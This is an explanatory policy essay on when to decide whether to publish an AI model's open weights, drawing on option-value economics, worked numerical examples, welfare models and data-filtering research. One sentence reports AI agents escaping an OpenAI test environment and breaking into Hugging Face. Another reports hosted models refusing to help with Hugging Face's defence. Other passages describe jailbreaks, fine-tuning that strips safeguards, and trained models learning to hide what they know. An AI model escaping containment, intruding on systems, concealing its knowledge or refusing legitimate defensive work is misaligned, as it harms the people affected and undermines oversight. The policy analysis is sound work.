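# Open-weight release: deciding at training approval or after the trained model is evaluated

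## Two moments for deciding whether to publish a model's weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Other developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and let customers use the models through an app, a website or a programming interface. Whether to release weights became a US policy question in October 2023, when an executive order required the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights.

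Some proposals for governing AI would require an authority's permission for large training runs. The authority would have to choose when to decide whether the weights can be published. It could demand a binding promise about the weights before training starts, when nobody has seen the model, or keep them unpublished until the trained model has been tested, and then decide. No international body approves training runs today, and rules for one exist only as proposals, so the evidence on how either option works in practice comes from companies, national governments and other fields of research.

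### Weights, and what others can do with them

A model computes an output from an input, such as a typed question. Its weights are the numbers that govern this computation. During training, the developer runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, also called parameters, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk. When training ends, the weights are a set of files. Anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model without having paid to train it.

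Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) explains that open source in the traditional sense also covers the materials needed to study and rebuild a system. Developers of open-weight models commonly keep their training data and training code private. Their licences can also be more restrictive. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes that the terms of Meta's Llama 2 depart from the accepted definition of open-source software. These distinctions matter less for misuse, because running or altering a model takes only the weights and some ordinary software.

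The report required by the 2023 order, written by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes how publishing a model's weights changes what people can do with it. Users can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, such as text in a language that the original data neglected. This takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. Users can also modify the model without new data, through quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper machines, or pruning, which deletes some of the weights. Attackers can use the same methods, for instance by fine-tuning a model to remove safeguards such as its training to refuse dangerous requests, and can then give the altered copy to others.

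After publication, the developer also cannot see how the model is used, moderate that use or withdraw access, because users run the model on their own machines or rented ones. Their data never reaches the developer, and both hospitals and criminals may want that privacy.

Hosted access, meaning use of the model through the developer's own service, leaves these powers with the developer. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider can monitor requests, limit their rate, check who the users are and block them at any time. Customers depend on the provider, which may change the model without notice and can see whatever they send it. Hosted safeguards are not secure either. Users "jailbreak" models by wording requests to get past the protections, and some providers offer fine-tuning through their interface, which researchers have used to strip protections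 from OpenAI's GPT-4. With hosted access, though, a provider that discovers the abuse can still act on it.

### What the parties know at each step of a training run

Before a training run, the developer chooses the model's size and design, the data and the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training approval, the permission to start, would come at this point. Proposed rules would typically require it above a compute threshold, a set number of FLOP. An authority can inspect the plan, the developer's security and its past conduct, but because there is no model to test yet, it has to rely on forecasts of what a run of that size will produce.

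Pre-training follows, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of data. For a language model, that data can contain trillions of fragments of text called tokens. Developers can test intermediate copies of the model. These tests are informative but tend to understate the final model's abilities, because a model that has only been pre-trained follows instructions poorly.

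In post-training, the developer uses smaller, more selective sets of examples and feedback to teach the model to follow instructions, work through long tasks and refuse certain requests. The model's abilities can grow considerably at this stage. Because the refusals are stored in the weights, further training by somebody else can remove them. Many hosted services also run classifiers, which are separate, smaller programs that screen requests and answers. These aren't part of the weights, so someone who downloads the weights either wouldn't get them or could switch them off.

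Evaluation comes next and provides the first evidence about the finished model. Developers, and sometimes governments or outside specialists, measure what the model can do and try to break its safeguards. If the developer may publish the weights, the tests need to go further than they would for a hosted product, because others will modify the published model. To account for this, testers can run a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which they train the model to perform harmful tasks to estimate what a skilled attacker could do with it.

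Many developers then offer hosted access before they publish any weights, and large numbers of users try things that no tester thought of. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after a model's launch, whereas US developers often take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. It also judges that safety reviews explained most of the early delays and that commercial motives now explain more of them, so a long gap doesn't prove that testing took a long time. A developer may also skip this period and publish the weights on launch day.

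A developer keeps learning about a model after publishing its weights, as outsiders study it and misuse comes to light, but can no longer change or withdraw the copies in circulation. NTIA saw this as a problem for any regulator, because the evidence that would justify restricting a model's weights might appear only after the model's release.

### Four designs

An authority that approves training runs could build the release question into its rules in four ways.

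| Design | What binds from training approval | What test results can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to withhold | The developer may not publish the weights | Nothing, unless the rules let the authority lift the ban |
| Commitment to publish | The developer must publish the weights | Nothing, unless the promise contains an exception |
| Deferred decision | The developer may not publish until evaluation results exist and the authority has ruled on them | The whole release decision |
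| Conditional commitment | Release criteria, for developer and authority alike | Whether the model meets the criteria |

A commitment to withhold a model's weights requires no evidence about the finished model. The developer knows before it spends the money that it will have to earn its return without releasing them, and the authority can require the security that secret weights need from the first day. Developers usually commit to publishing in exchange for something, such as public funding or computing time, and the people who will benefit can plan around that commitment.

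The deferred decision and the conditional commitment both keep the weights unpublished until testing ends, but they differ in whether the authority keeps its discretion afterwards. Under a deferred decision, the authority weighs the results as it sees fit, so the developer trains the model without knowing whether it will be allowed to publish the weights. Under a conditional commitment, the authority binds itself to criteria before training. For example, it might agree that the developer may publish if a worst-case fine-tuning test shows that the model gives no more help with cyberattacks than public models already do. The developer can plan around such criteria, but someone has to write them before the model exists, and the authority would have no ground for refusing publication over a danger they omit.

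Withholding and deferring are also harder to tell apart if an authority may lift a commitment to withhold, because in both cases the weights stay unpublished unless the authority acts. But a deferred decision entitles the developer to an answer once the evaluation results are in, whereas under a commitment to withhold, the developer must first persuade the authority to reopen the question.

### The asymmetry

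A developer that has kept a model's weights private can still publish them later. OpenAI withheld GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 out of concern about spam and offensive output, among other things, and released it nine months later. But in CSET's words, "once opened, a model cannot later be closed or effectively contained." Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can delete a file, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on. Mistral AI, a French company, released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

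The two commitments in the four designs differ in how long they can be reversed, even when both are made on the same day. If the rules allow, an authority can relax a commitment to withhold the weights after a year of reassuring evidence. It can also release a developer from a commitment to publish, but only until the weights are published, because publication can't be undone. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known its option value. The size of that gain here depends on how much the tests reveal.

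Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but not everyone can run the model. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, needs at least eight high-end Nvidia processors even in compressed form. That hardware costs about $200,000 before servers, or about $300,000 for the model at its original precision. Kimi K3 is several times larger. Models of this size mostly run in commercial data centres, and NTIA thought that legal takedown requests would affect them more than small models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can also work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. These measures can make a published model harder to use but do not retrieve it, and they will probably become less effective as hardware gets cheaper and compression improves.

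### June 2026: the withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two products built on one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

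Three days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received an order under US export-control law to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

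The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic thought the finding minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could write the same demonstration, though Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion. It complied anyway, and over the next two weeks it trained a new classifier. By its figures, the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests.

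On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, which *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

If the weights had been downloadable, Anthropic could not have switched off access, admitted approved organisations first, or installed its new classifier on other people's machines. Publishing them would also have blurred the distinction between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because part of the difference is screening that sits outside the model. The episode shows how much testing before launch can miss, or at least how widely a government and a developer can disagree, three days after launch, about what the tests had established.

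The withdrawal inconvenienced customers, and some took it as a warning. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that it increased interest in open models, particularly Chinese ones, among businesses that had built on a service and lost it overnight. Oren Michels, who heads the software company Barndoor AI, told the paper that relying on one frontier model makes whatever a company is building much less reliable.

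### Limits of the asymmetry

Weights that a developer withholds can still be stolen. In early 2023 the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company had shared with approved researchers, leaked onto the open internet. A theft of this kind is as irreversible as publication, but the developer hasn't decided to release the weights, and the thief gets them first. A commitment to withhold weights is therefore only as reliable as the security protecting them. Hosted access also lets others copy some of a model's ability through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, sometimes millions of them, without obtaining the weights. US companies have accused Chinese competitors of doing this, though RedMonk calls the accusations unsubstantiated.

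The effect of withholding weights also depends on what is already public. NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If a rival has published an equally capable model, keeping a second one secret protects very little. Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's K2 line of open-weight models, was one of the models that reproduced the June demonstration in Anthropic's tests, and no order to Anthropic could have restricted it. NTIA cautioned, however, that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to distribute another.

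Withholding weights also does harm, some of which later publication cannot undo. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that had escaped an OpenAI test environment broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face asked leading hosted models for help with its defence, but their safeguards made them refuse, so it used GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Had no capable open model existed that week, publishing one in the autumn would not have helped. A more ordinary harm is that companies miss out on savings. The bank Revolut told Cybernews, for *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, that moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models had cut its coding costs by 90 percent. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues more broadly that the greater danger at present is government restricting how the industry develops and favouring closed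 models over open ones.

A model also loses its value quickly. If an authority lifts a commitment to withhold the weights after eighteen months, researchers and small firms get a model that better ones have overtaken, and many will already have built their work on another model. Much of the benefit of publishing may be lost by then, even though the right to publish remains.

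## The value of waiting for test results

When an authority waits for test results, researchers and businesses receive the model later and get less from it. In the 1970s economists worked out how to judge when information is worth waiting for. They were studying whether to develop wild land, a choice that, like releasing a model's weights, cannot be undone.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea for decisions about whether to develop land or preserve it. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest case. A decision-maker can develop a tract of land now, or leave it alone and decide again in the next period. Development is permanent. The decision-maker doesn't yet know whether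 the land will be worth more developed or wild, but will know by the next period.

One way to value leaving the land alone is to replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and pick the choice with the better average. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts did this, himself included. It overlooks the fact that the decision-maker will know more when the choice comes round again. A better calculation lets the decision-maker choose after seeing the facts, and the difference between the two results is the option value:

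option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

B₀ is the future benefit if the land stays wild, B₁ is the future benefit if someone develops it, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The term before the minus sign is the average benefit of choosing after the facts are known. The term after it is the best average benefit the decision-maker can get by choosing in advance. For a release decision, B₀ is the benefit if the model's weights stay private, and B₁ is the benefit if they are made public.

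The difference can't be negative, because a decision-maker who has seen the facts can still make the same choice as one who hasn't. An unbiased decider therefore never loses by waiting for free information. Fisher's result doesn't depend on an aversion to risk, so it also holds for someone who cares only about the average outcome.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached the same result for business investment in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In their example, as Fisher retells it, a firm can build a factory now or wait one period, and it can't recover the cost once it builds. The price of the product will rise or fall in the next period and then stay there. A firm that builds now is stuck with the factory if the price falls. A firm that waits loses one period's income but builds only if the price has risen. Fisher shows that the value of the option to postpone the investment has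 the same formula as the value of preserving the land. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, repeats the usual conclusion of this literature that a firm should generally require more than a positive expected return before making an irreversible investment. By the same reasoning, expected benefits that only slightly exceed expected harms don't justify publishing a model's weights today if better evidence is due next month.

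The OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis gives three conditions for the result: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. The new information must also be capable of changing the choice. If a model is so weak that no plausible test result would lead an authority to withhold it, the two terms of the formula are equal and the option value is zero. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that the option value cannot exceed the value of the information, so poor tests limit the value of waiting.

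Waiting for test results also leaves only the release decision open. By the time testing starts, the developer has already chosen the model's scale and how much to invest in safety training, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists among the decisions that nobody can revise after release.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is dangerous with probability p. Publishing the weights of a safe model brings a benefit of 10, publishing those of a dangerous model does harm of 100 in the same unit, and withholding the weights gives 0. Testing delays publication, which reduces the benefit from a safe model to 9. The tests catch 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly fail 10 percent of safe ones, and the authority publishes every model that passes. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the error rates of real tests this precisely.

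The expected values are:

- commit to publish: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p
- commit to withhold: 0
- decide after tests: 0.9 × 9(1 − p) − 0.2 × 100p = 8.1 − 28.1p

Of 100 such models with p = 0.2, 80 are safe and 20 are dangerous. Publishing them all gains 800 and loses 2,000, or −12 per model. If the authority tests them first, 72 safe models pass and gain 9 each, or 648 altogether. Four dangerous models also pass and lose 400 in total. The net gain is 248, or 2.48 per model, so deciding after the tests is better than committing beforehand either to publish or to withhold.

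| Probability that the model is dangerous | Commit to publish | Commit to withhold | Decide after tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.90 | 0 | 7.82 |
| 5% | 4.50 | 0 | 6.70 |
| 10% | −1.00 | 0 | 5.29 |
| 20% | −12.00 | 0 | 2.48 |
| 25% | −17.50 | 0 | 1.08 |
| 35% | −28.50 | 0 | −1.74 |

Deferral is best when p is between about 2.3 and 28.8 percent. Below that range, the model is so likely to be safe that the tests rarely change the decision, and the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of testing. Above it, too many dangerous models pass the tests and are published. The figure at 35 percent is negative only because the authority publishes every model that passes. About 11 percent of those models are still dangerous, which is too many at these stakes, so an authority that could use its judgement would withhold them all and do exactly as well as if it had committed to withholding from the start.

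At p = 0.2, perfect, instant tests would be worth 8 per model, since the authority would publish only the safe 80 percent. Of that 8, the authority loses 4 to dangerous models that pass the tests, 0.8 to safe models that fail, and 0.72 to delay. Because dangerous models that pass cause the largest loss, slower testing is often worthwhile. If a longer evaluation reduced the gain by another tenth of its original value but raised the catch rate from 80 to 84 percent, the authority would gain slightly overall.

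At p = 0.2, deferral is better than a commitment to withhold only while the gain from a safe model, initially 10, stays above about 5.6. If a model lost its value evenly over eighteen months, the authority would have about eight months to decide. The typical delays between launch and publication that RedMonk reports are well under that.

The size of the possible loss matters more. If publishing a dangerous model loses 1,000 instead of 100, deferral is best only when p is between about 0.2 and 3.9 percent. Above that range, tests that miss one dangerous model in five are no longer good enough, and the authority might as well commit to withholding. An authority that fears a catastrophe can therefore reasonably either demand much better tests or rule out publication before training.

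### When only use reveals the danger

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes "independent learning", in which information about the land arrives over time whether or not anyone develops it. Evaluations of an unpublished model fit that assumption well because they produce results while the weights stay private.

Waiting for test results doesn't reveal everything about a model's risks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that improvements made after release can raise a model's capabilities well beyond what its initial safety evaluations showed. NTIA saw the same problem for regulators. If publishing a model were the only way to learn how dangerous it is, waiting would delay the authority's decision without giving it any new information.

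*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) examines proposals to delay AI adoption until its harms are understood, and finds that whether delay is worthwhile depends on how regulators learn about those harms. If they learn from real-world use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals harms sooner and lets society react. The case for faster adoption is even stronger when adoption is reversible.

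That last condition separates hosted access from publishing the weights. The developer of a hosted model learns from real users and can still withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Gans's reasoning therefore supports an early hosted launch much better than early publication of the weights. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* reaches a similar conclusion for companies that buy AI. A pilot gives the company experience while preserving the choice about full deployment, whereas waiting without a pilot only preserves the choice.

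Observing how people use a hosted model doesn't show what they could do by retraining its weights. A worst-case fine-tuning test shows some of this, but it can't cover every technique that outsiders might invent in the following two years.

Authorities can also learn by releasing a technology in steps. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time. In their model, the best path of adoption is gradual and usually speeds up later. If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption. A developer can't release one model's weights gradually, because a complete copy gives full access to the model, but it can publish a small version first and the large one months later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Hanemann cautioned in 1989 that some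 conclusions about option value need modification when the choice is a matter of degree instead of all or nothing, so the simple formula is only a rough guide to staged releases.

### Pressure at the moment of release

In the worked example, a failed test stops publication. In practice, an authority may publish some failed models anyway, under pressure from the developer, customers or politicians. At p = 0.2, 24 of every 100 models fail, and 16 of those are dangerous. Publishing a failed model therefore loses about 64 on average, while waiting for test results gains only 2.48 per model, averaged over all models. If the authority publishes more than about 16 percent of the failed models, roughly four of the 24, these losses exceed the gain from waiting, and a commitment to withhold would have been better.

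The pressure the authority can tolerate depends heavily on the risk. At p = 0.1, deferral remains better than either commitment until the authority publishes about 74 percent of the failed models. At p = 0.25, that threshold is about 6 percent. Refusing too many passing models does less damage at these levels of risk. The authority loses part of its gain but never does worse than if it had committed to withholding.

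The option-value literature has a version of this objection. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, who argued that a decision taken in steps is an option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to choose, a bounded downside and a real decision to make at the end. If everyone involved knows that the authority will approve publication once the model exists, deferring the decision is just committing to publish after a delay, which is the worst choice in the table at p = 0.2.

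Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem, which economists call time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The plan that is best in advance stops being best when the time comes to carry it out, and others anticipate this. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build houses. The government would rather not pay for flood defences, and says so. But once people have built houses there, protecting the houses is better than letting them flood. People expect this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for defences it never wanted. If the government could bind itself not to build the defences, people would not build the houses and it would have nothing to pay for.

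A developer that expects the authority to give way can do something similar with a model. It can plan the training run around publication, sign up partners who will build on the weights, and arrive at the release decision with contracts and jobs at stake. Refusal would then do more economic damage than it would have before training, even if the model is exactly as dangerous as the authority feared. In the example, the payoff from withholding would fall below 0.

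The money already spent on training adds to the pressure to publish, although it shouldn't. That money is gone whatever the authority decides, so an unbiased decider would compare only the future benefits and harms of publishing. In practice, the developer's investors and staff will point to the expense, and it is easy to confuse the cost of training with the benefits the finished model could still bring, which do belong in the comparison.

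A formal model gives some support to the idea that financial pressure matters most for decisions that are hard to reverse. In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) models a firm that can make cheap, reversible updates to its AI product or costly changes of direction. Debt doesn't affect the timing of the reversible updates in his model, but it can distort the timing of the harder-to-reverse changes, up to a limit. The analogy to open-weight release is loose, because Buhai studies value to the firm, not to society, and his irreversible step is adopting a new architecture, not publishing weights.

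This is the best argument for binding the developer before training, when it has spent little and can still choose another project. A developer that knows it may never publish won't build its business on publication, so it will put less pressure on the authority later. The argument is weaker if the authority can lift the ban, because an authority that can't refuse to let a finished model be published may not be able to keep a ban on one either. A ban written into a law or an international agreement would be harder to lift than one that a single office can waive.

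A conditional commitment is meant to combine the benefits of both approaches. The authority still uses the information from the tests but gives up the discretion that leaves it open to pressure. If the release criteria hold, the 2.48 in the example is unchanged. The developer and its allies may instead pressure the people who run the tests or try to influence the wording of the criteria.

None of this supports an early commitment to publish. *Superintelligence Strategy* opposes any promise to release weights regardless of the risks, and calls for thorough testing and independent evaluation of models that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. In the worked example, committing to publish is the best choice only if the risk is below 2.3 percent.

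Competition is harder to classify as mere pressure. If a rival publishes a comparable model while the authority is still testing, the developer will demand to publish too. The developer has an obvious commercial motive, but the rival's release may also have changed the facts relevant to the decision.

### Substitutes, attackers and defenders

An equally capable public model lowers the marginal risk of publishing another one, but it also lowers the added benefit. If existing models halved both the gain and the loss in the worked example, every figure in the table would halve and the ranking of the options would stay the same. Existing models can change the ranking only if they reduce the gain and the loss by different proportions. If they already supplied 95 percent of the harm but little of the benefit, publishing a dangerous model would lose 5 instead of 100, and at p = 0.2 committing to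 publish would be worth 7, compared with 6.28 for waiting.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models on prominent benchmarks, which limits how long a developer can hold back a capability by withholding one model. It also warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase in the total. This could happen even if each developer in a series argued correctly that its own release added little risk.

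Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a welfare model on the question of which side finds substitutes faster. A laboratory has a model that can help both attackers and defenders, for instance in cybersecurity. It chooses one of four release policies:

- controlled access, in which it keeps the weights and offers hosted or restricted use
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and the public gets the weights later
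- immediate publication of the weights with default safeguards
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions

Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can get around controlled access by stealing the weights, distilling the hosted model or using a foreign one. Defenders look for substitutes too, but many are small organisations or open-source maintainers with fewer resources. Commey gives each group a rate λ at which it finds an adequate substitute, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. A third group, opportunistic attackers, mostly use whatever is easy to get.

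Withholding a model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access over defenders exactly when the attackers' λ is higher. Publishing it adds more for the group that would otherwise have waited longer. If the model's usefulness to a group is q, publication adds q × e^(−λt) to that group's expected capability t years later. With the baseline values, publication adds about 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders after one year. The order can easily reverse. In one of Commey's counterexamples, defenders are the faster group, and publication adds about 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders.

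Faster attackers don't automatically make publication the better policy, since it also arms opportunistic attackers and can't be undone. Commey works out when the ranking reverses in a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability. Controlled access beats publication while sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes, and loses to it once their rate passes a threshold:

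λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

Here ρ is the discount rate, which sets how much less future harms and benefits count than present ones. θ is the advantage controlled access would have if sophisticated attackers never found a substitute, divided by the total harm these attackers would do over time with the capability the model gives them. If θ is one half and ρ has its baseline value of 0.35, the threshold is 0.35, and publication is better if attackers would need less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is three quarters, publication is better only if they would need less than about 11 months.

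The threshold exists only if θ lies between 0 and 1. If opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are severe enough, controlled access is better however fast the sophisticated attackers are, and if broad access is beneficial enough, publication is better even if those attackers are slow.

A defender-first window succeeds only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average to deploy their protection, while attackers need three months to find a substitute. A one-year window then succeeds only 11 percent of the time, and even an endless one would succeed only one time in nine.

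Commey then compares all four policies in a fuller model, first at the baseline and then at 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. The table below also gives the results for a wider set of input ranges. Higher welfare is better, and its units have no meaning outside the model.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Best policy in the main set of combinations | Best policy with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
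| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

At the baseline, the defender-first window is narrowly the best option, with a length of 1.72 years. Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation, because the model caps the window at two years and the best length is close to that cap. How often each option is best depends heavily on the parameter ranges chosen. Controlled access is best in only 7.7 percent of parameter combinations when the ranges are narrow, but in almost a third when they are wide, about as often as safeguarded open weights.

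The speed at which attackers find substitutes isn't enough to determine which policy is best, because the results also depend on opportunistic misuse and the assumed benefits of broader access. As sophisticated attackers go from the slowest to the fastest quarter of the range, the share for controlled access falls from 25.3 to 12.9 percent. The share rises from 2.5 to 38.2 percent as opportunistic misuse goes from its lowest to its highest quarter, and falls from 31.5 to 6.5 percent as the assumed benefits of broader access grow.

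Commey describes the inputs as illustrative and says that the shares are not probabilities. Safeguarded open weights won in 43.6 percent of the combinations examined, which does not mean that publication has a 43.6 percent chance of being right. Several quantities needed for a forecast remain unmeasured, including the time attackers need to find a substitute through any channel. The useful results are the list of things to measure and the finding that each of the four policies wins in some combinations.

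Commey's model also starts after the laboratory has trained its AI model. It includes no training approval and no test whose result could change the choice, because the uncertainty is about when each group will find a substitute. It therefore leaves out the option value that deferring the decision is meant to capture. Commey also assumes that the laboratory keeps to its announced policy and timing, which removes the problem of pressure. The practical advice is closer to deferral, though. Commey recommends that a release review state in advance what would reopen the decision, such as new foreign weights or a sharp fall in the cost of running the AI model.

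Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, also start from a finished model and focus on the defender-first window. In their game, a laboratory announces how long defenders will have exclusive access. Defenders then race to patch software vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. Defenders must find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only a working exploit. The laboratory weighs the defenders' welfare against a cost for each week of delay.

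When both sides get each new model at the same time, defenders gain little. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and defender welfare rises only from −13.79 to −13.22. If the defenders have Mythos Preview while the attackers have its predecessor, defender welfare rises to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26. Withholding the model from everyone doesn't help, because then neither side gets ahead.

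Landolt and colleagues find that early access for defenders is the best policy in 80 to 95 percent of their simulations, depending on the model. In their main case, with two vulnerabilities, the best early-access window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. The evidence for the simulations' inputs is thin. The capability figures come from five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1, which rated the models from benchmark results. Landolt and colleagues also set the cost of delay inside the range where a window of intermediate length is best. Because their simulations treat public access as a single step, they can't show whether publishing the weights at the end of the window is better than opening a hosted service to everyone.

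### Why developers would choose to publish

An authority also needs to know what developers would do without it. Unlike in Commey's game, the players in *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) choose openness while they are still competing to develop AI. A team that opens its model gets benefits such as outside improvements or a better reputation with recruits, but its rivals gain too. Each team cares about how far it is ahead of or behind its best competitor.

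A team opens its model when it gains more from the community than its best rival gains from the release. Suppose the leading team stands at 100 and its nearest rival at 90. If openness would add 5 to the leader and 8 to the rival, the lead would shrink from 10 to 7, so the leader stays closed. A team at 60 that would add 5 to itself and only 2 to the leader would narrow its gap by 3, so it opens. Teams far behind usually have little to offer the leaders, so the theoretical model predicts more openness among them.

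Before training, a trailing developer may promise to publish its model because openness suits a developer in its position. If the training run puts it in the lead, keeping the promise will no longer be in its interest, and it will want to get out of it. A leading developer could easily accept a commitment to withhold its model, because it would have kept the model closed anyway, but the same commitment would deprive a trailing rival of its main way of catching up. However, the theoretical model leaves out misuse and test results, so it cannot be used to judge which AI models are safe to publish.

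In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) use data on Hugging Face models to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They conclude that longer-term aims play the central role in developers' decisions to release models openly. If so, a few weeks of testing need not remove a developer's reason to publish, although releasing after a rival might.

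Requiring a developer to open its model can also change its behaviour before anyone tests the model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that an established developer's change in licence fees in response to such a requirement can leave society worse off. The paper adds that giving a regulator confidential access need not help competitors as public release does. An authority could therefore get the information it is waiting for without imposing the commercial cost of publication, though the paper doesn't establish that this would increase overall welfare.

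Mladenovic and colleagues leave to future work both players' uncertainty about the gains from openness and public statements that partly commit a player. A promise made at training approval would involve both, so their model can't yet predict how often a developer would keep it.

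## What has to be settled before training: data filtering and capability forecasts

Waiting for test results is useful only if the finished model has a fair chance of passing, which depends partly on choices the developer makes before training. People who download the weights can train refusals away, so a developer that wants more durable protection has to build it in during training, and usually has to plan it before the run starts. An authority therefore has a technical reason to act at training approval, even if it decides on release later.

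### Why late safeguards don't last

OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed have appeared since.

Researchers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models, a technique called unlearning. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the best of these methods hold up for only several hundred steps (updates of the weights) of further training aimed at undoing them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that it is hard to remove afterwards. Later training often teaches a model only to hide what it knows.

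Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject from the pre-training data so that the model doesn't learn the subject. An attacker then has to teach it to the model instead of reviving what the model already knows.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well data filtering works. They couldn't responsibly experiment with real weapons knowledge, so their proxy was published biology that is harmless in itself but close to what someone planning a biological attack would need. WMDP-Bio, an existing multiple-choice exam, measures how much of this biology a model knows.

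Their filter first flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The stronger version deleted all flagged documents, which made up about 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training data and 9.4 percent of those in a smaller, science-heavy set used in the last stage of pre-training. In the weaker version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the last stage and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed there to 5 percent. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training, even in the most demanding version. The word list was crude, though. In a test set that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

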